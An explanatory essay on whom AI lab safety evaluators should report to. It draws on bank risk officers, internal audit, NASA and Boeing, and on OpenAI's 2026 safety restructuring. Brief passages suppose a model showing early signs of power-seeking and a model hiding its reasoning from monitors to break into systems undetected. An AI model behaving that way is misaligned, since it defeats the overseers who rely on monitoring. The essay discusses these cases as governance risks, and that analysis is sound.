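Reviewers who report to the board can give it bad news without having to get it past an executive first. During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better than other American banks. However, careful banks may have been more likely to choose that arrangement, so the reporting line may not explain their better results. The cases of NASA and Boeing show in more detail how reporting lines work when engineers have to judge their employer's product.

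At an AI lab, reporting lines matter most for the staff who test models and write the reports that a safety committee reads. Even a committee with outside members and a veto can get all its evidence from people whose boss wants to release the model.

### What a manager controls

A reviewer's managers set her pay, decide whether to promote her, and give her team its staff and computing power. They also usually read her report first. An executive who dislikes a finding can usually delay or soften it without ordering anyone to change it. He can ask for another week of tests, move the worst result to an appendix, or let a summary describe a safeguard that failed in 12 of 40 trials as "mostly effective".

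Managers can also weaken a finding as they pass it up the company. Suppose a bad test result has to go through four managers to reach the board's committee, and each passes it on without softening it 90% of the time. The committee then gets the full result 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the rate for each manager is 80%, the committee gets it 41% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a result can be weakened or lost even when every manager is fairly honest.

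Managers also remove false alarms and explain technical results, and part-time directors need that help. A lab could keep this benefit by letting managers add comments to a report but not change or withhold it.

### Internal auditors and their two bosses

Large companies typically use internal audit to get information to the board without relying on executives. Internal audit is a team of employees who check whether the company's methods for controlling risk work. Its head reports to the board's audit committee on what the team examines and finds, and usually to an executive on administrative matters such as expenses and office space. Under the profession's standards, the board should also approve the team's budget and the appointment or removal of its head.

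*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes where internal audit fits in a common division of labour called the Three Lines Model. The people who make the product are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists help them and challenge them. Internal auditors stay out of both jobs and report to the board on how well the other two groups do them. At a lab, engineers would build a model, the safety team would test it, and the auditors would check whether the tests were any good. For example, the safety team might report that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and the auditors might warn that the requests were too easy.

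Separating the reporting lines for substance and administration often leaves executives with some influence over auditors. An auditor still needs executives' cooperation to get documents and interviews, and may want to work for them later.

Reporting to the board can make internal auditors less willing to rate a risk as high. In an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), experienced internal auditors judged the risk of fraud in a hypothetical case. Those who were to report to the board's audit committee felt more personally threatened by giving a high rating than those who were to report to management, and they rated the risk lower. One likely reason is that telling the board about a problem escalates it, and the auditor still has to work with the executives afterwards. Because the case was hypothetical, the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, but it suggests that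 people who report directly to the board need protection.

Many companies also use internal audit to train future managers, who spend a few years there before moving into management. This attracts ambitious people, but they audit managers who may soon be their bosses. Messier and colleagues (2011) found that outside auditors charged higher fees to companies that did this. In a related experiment, outside auditors considered such internal auditors less objective, though no less competent. Christ and colleagues (2015) found that companies that rotated staff through internal audit into management had lower-quality financial reporting. Companies chose their own staffing systems, so other differences between them could explain part of the fee and reporting results.

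A lab would have the same problem if its evaluators saw a job building models as their next promotion. They would avoid annoying the head of research even if nobody threatened them.

### Bank risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks provide the best data on reporting lines because many of them faced the same financial crisis at once. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared up to 372 American banks by whether the chief risk officer reported directly to the board or to someone else, such as the chief executive. It measured each bank's stock return and its return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' money.

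Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did significantly better on both measures, in most cases by losing less. The usual indicators of good governance (board independence, board size and the chief executive's shareholding) mostly had no significant relationship with performance, or were associated with worse results. A highly independent board could still hear about its bank's mortgage losses too late to act.

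Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the overall strength of banks' risk management. A bank scores higher if it has a chief risk officer, if that officer is senior and well paid compared with the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee is experienced and meets often. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower "tail risk", a measure of how badly a bank's shares do on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also predicted lower tail risk in the next.

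The index mostly measures status. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive probably has more influence than one who formally reports to the board but ranks below every head of trading. It would therefore be useful to compare the pay and rank of a lab's head of safety with those of its head of research.

#### Did careful banks choose better reporting lines?

Neither study assigned reporting lines at random. A cautious chief executive might both lend carefully and let the risk officer report to the board. The reporting line could then be a sign of caution and have no effect of its own.

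An invented example shows how large the resulting illusion could be. Suppose 100 careful banks each lose 20% of their value in a crisis, and 100 careless banks each lose 40%. Suppose also that the risk officer reports to the board at 60 of the careful banks and 20 of the careless ones, and that the reporting line has no effect on any bank's losses.

| Risk officer reports to | Careful banks | Careless banks | Average loss |
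|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Someone else | 40 | 80 | 33% |

A researcher who saw only the averages would think that reporting to the board had saved banks 8 percentage points.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem in a 2010 version of their study, which followed the 74 largest listed bank holding companies from 2000 to 2008. They compared each bank with itself in other years, to remove the effect of any lasting difference in caution between banks. They also allowed for a bank's past risk affecting the strength of its later controls. The relationship remained in both cases.

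These checks make it more likely that the effect is real, but they can't rule out every alternative. If a new chief executive arrived, cut back on risky loans and promoted the risk officer in the same year, comparing the bank with its own past would still make the officer look effective. The bias could also make risk officers look less effective than they are, because a bank that plans to take more risk has more need of a strong one. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that strong risk functions help when they fit the bank's business model and culture.

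These studies mainly measured what happened to the banks and their shareholders, so their findings may not fully apply to AI labs. When a bank makes bad loans, its shareholders lose money, which gives its board a financial reason to listen to a worried risk officer. Much of the harm from an AI lab's dangerous model could fall on people other than its shareholders, so a board that thinks mainly about the share price might listen less closely to safety reviewers.

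### NASA after the Columbia accident

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue the pictures. The damaged wing failed during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report in August 2003, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it, and its managers also had to meet a launch schedule. The board concluded that cost and schedule pressure could influence safety decisions without anyone intending it. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them.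 NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA now gives its engineering, safety and medical authorities their own chains of command, separate from the programmes they review. If a programme manager and a technical authority disagree, the dispute can go up both chains until it reaches the NASA administrator.

This system had an early test in June 2006, when NASA was preparing for its second shuttle flight since the accident. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, refused to recommend a launch because foam on part of the fuel tank could still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

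O'Connor and Scolese had no veto, but their separate reporting line took their objection, under their own names, to Griffin, who made the final decision and had to explain publicly why he disagreed. In 2003, by contrast, the engineers' worries about the wing had faded within the programme. The safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 5% chance of disaster would also end well 95% of the time.

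### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Those who work at Boeing owe their legal duty to the FAA, but Boeing sets their pay.

The FAA used to choose the engineers, who dealt directly with its staff. Under the system Boeing has used since 2009, the company selects them and they report to Boeing managers.

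Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led Congress to examine this system. The House transportation committee's 2020 report included an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. When the FAA questioned a small sample of authorised employees in 2021, about a third described problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the regulator.

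These surveys don't prove that the reporting line caused the pressure, because nobody ran the same survey under the older system. Still, many of the employees surveyed did not feel free to carry out their formal legal role.

Congress responded in 2020 by making it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with such employees. Boeing also reorganised how it managed them. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible through salaries and layoff rankings. The panel also described a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees over safety culture.

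The panel's finding is probably the most useful for AI labs. Changing whom reviewers report to helps, but less than it should if their old managers still influence their pay and job security.

### Internal audit at an AI lab

Schuett argues that AI labs should adopt internal audit because it would address several weaknesses in how they judge their own models. The people who build a model often also test it during training, and they may play down a worrying result without realising it. A lab may also follow its safety framework only superficially, since admitting that a safeguard is inadequate could mean an expensive pause. Auditors could sit in on the meetings where staff interpret test results, interview those staff separately and challenge their conclusions.

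An audit team could also receive warnings from staff. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. She could tell the auditors, who could inform the board without revealing secrets outside the company. OpenAI's staff could have used such a channel to bypass the executives who reportedly dismissed their warnings about poor monitoring in 2026.

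Schuett also describes three limits of internal audit. It slows work down, and staff may resist it if they fear it will expose their mistakes. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could have added weeks or months by finding faults in its methods. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over the auditors, so he recommends outside checks as well. Finally, few people understand both auditing and frontier AI well enough to judge a lab's tests.

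The leading labs have been slow to adopt the idea, as their low scores for internal audit from Stelling and colleagues suggest.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what the auditors would do. It distinguishes between examining a model, the systems around it, and the people and rules that govern its release.

| What auditors examine | Examples | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
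|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters that block harmful answers | Fast | High |
| Systems around the model | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | At a medium rate | Medium |
| Governance | Safety committees, release decisions, powers to override | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits would add the most to a safety committee's work, because the committee already reviews models but can't easily review itself. For a lab's last five releases, an auditor could compare the evaluators' first drafts with the versions the committee saw. If serious warnings were repeatedly softened between the two, the board would know the reporting line had a problem.

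Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a lab that audited itself once a year would release about three models between audits. They suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, with quick reviews when something changes. The head of internal audit would propose the audit plan and the board would approve it, which would keep leadership from steering the auditors away from an awkward subject.

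The auditors could be employees, outsiders or a mixture. Employees pose less of a security risk but are less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which an internal head of audit can bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access to secrets.

### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Its eighth commitment covers who is responsible for the most serious risks. As Gomez and colleagues explain, a company must assign someone to check whether its risk management is adequate and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

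The code also bars the executive who monitors these risks from running the business activities that create them, such as research and product development. A company must give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Those who assess risk should be independent enough to do so without bias.

These duties cover most of what a reporting line affects, but they are general. The code doesn't specify how large the budget should be, and a chief executive could satisfy much of the commitment while personally choosing the head of internal audit and setting their bonus. The code still gives a regulator useful questions to ask. If a lab's safety staff waited three weeks for the computing power to run a test while the research team got theirs within a day, the lab would struggle to argue that it had provided enough.

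### OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026

A lab's leadership can weaken or strengthen a safety committee by reorganizing the staff who do its work, without changing the committee itself. OpenAI made two such changes in the summer of 2026, and the company and the Financial Times disagree about the extent of one of them.

In July, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

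An interim head who wants the permanent job is in an awkward position when she has to give executives bad news, because they will probably choose who gets it. Nothing suggests that Jain held anything back, and OpenAI was calling her its head of safety by August.

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team's assessments of whether models posed catastrophic risks were central to what the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee reviewed. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

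OpenAI denied this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its earlier article and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which said it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and neither side disputes that different senior staff were assigned different risks.

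The disagreement may depend on what counts as a team. Several specialists who report to the same head of safety could work together closely or hardly at all. For a safety committee, it matters more whether somebody below Jain is still responsible for assessing the combined risk. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a model is good at breaking into systems but thinks its monitors will catch any attempt. Another lead finds that the model can hide its reasoning from those monitors. Each result might look tolerable alone, so somebody has to consider both to notice that the model could break into a system undetected.

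OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the wider restructuring as a way to create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He has a point, because evaluators who work with the research team see a model early and can get a fault fixed during training, when fixing it may take less work. If they sit in a separate department, they may not hear of a new model until it is nearly finished.

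Under the new structure, OpenAI still abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its test results. Staff who report to a research leader can evidently get bad news to the top of the company, at least when the problem is large enough.

The summer's departures may have mattered as much as the new structure, because a committee can keep all its formal powers and still lose the people who knew which test results to distrust. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams at the company, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). She had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025.

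It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's leadership consulted the board's Safety and Security Committee about any of this. If the committee's approval right doesn't cover decisions about who runs the safety teams, leadership can reorganise those teams, the committee's main source of evidence, without the committee's consent.

### Three reporting lines for a lab's evaluators

The evaluators who test a lab's models could report to the head of research, the chief executive or the board's safety committee. The table shows who would normally hold each power in each case if the lab had no special rules giving it to someone else. It assumes that if the evaluators report to the committee, the committee also controls their pay and budgets.

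| | Report to the head of research | Report to the chief executive | Report to the board's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut the budget? | The head of research, whose own projects need the same staff and computers | The chief executive | The committee, within a total that the board approves |
| Who can edit the report before the committee sees it? | The head of research, then the chief executive | The chief executive | No executive, though leadership can attach a reply |
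| Who can dismiss the author? | The head of research | The chief executive | The head of the evaluation team, with the committee's consent |
| Main advantage | Early access to models and the people building them | Enough authority to make other teams cooperate | The evaluators can tell the committee what leadership would prefer to leave out |
| Main weakness | The person whose model may fail controls the test | One person controls both the launch date and the evidence against it | Part-time directors can't manage a team from day to day |

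It is better for safety reviewers to report to the chief executive than to the head of research when those two disagree, but it makes little difference when both want a launch. The chief executive may also have less time than the head of research to read the full results, and so rely more on summaries.

Reporting to the board's committee gives evaluators the most protection in theory, but it could isolate them. Researchers may tell evaluators less if they think every casual remark will reach a director. The experiment by Norman and colleagues suggests that evaluators might also tone down their own reports. And if human resources still ranked evaluators for pay and layoffs based on research managers' comments, the evaluators would be in much the same position as Boeing's authorised employees.

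A lab can have some safety evaluators report to research teams and others to the board's committee. A lab with 60 evaluators, for example, could leave 54 with the research teams, where they would find and fix most problems early. The other six would report to the committee, which would set their pay and have to approve any dismissal. They could repeat a sample of the tests, read the original results and tell the committee when a summary had left something out. The research teams would lose little expertise, because only a tenth of the evaluators would move. Six people couldn't check everything, but neither the other 54 nor their managers would know in advance which reports would be checked.

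OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be able to use the nonprofit's right to staff under the California agreement to get such a team without leadership's approval.
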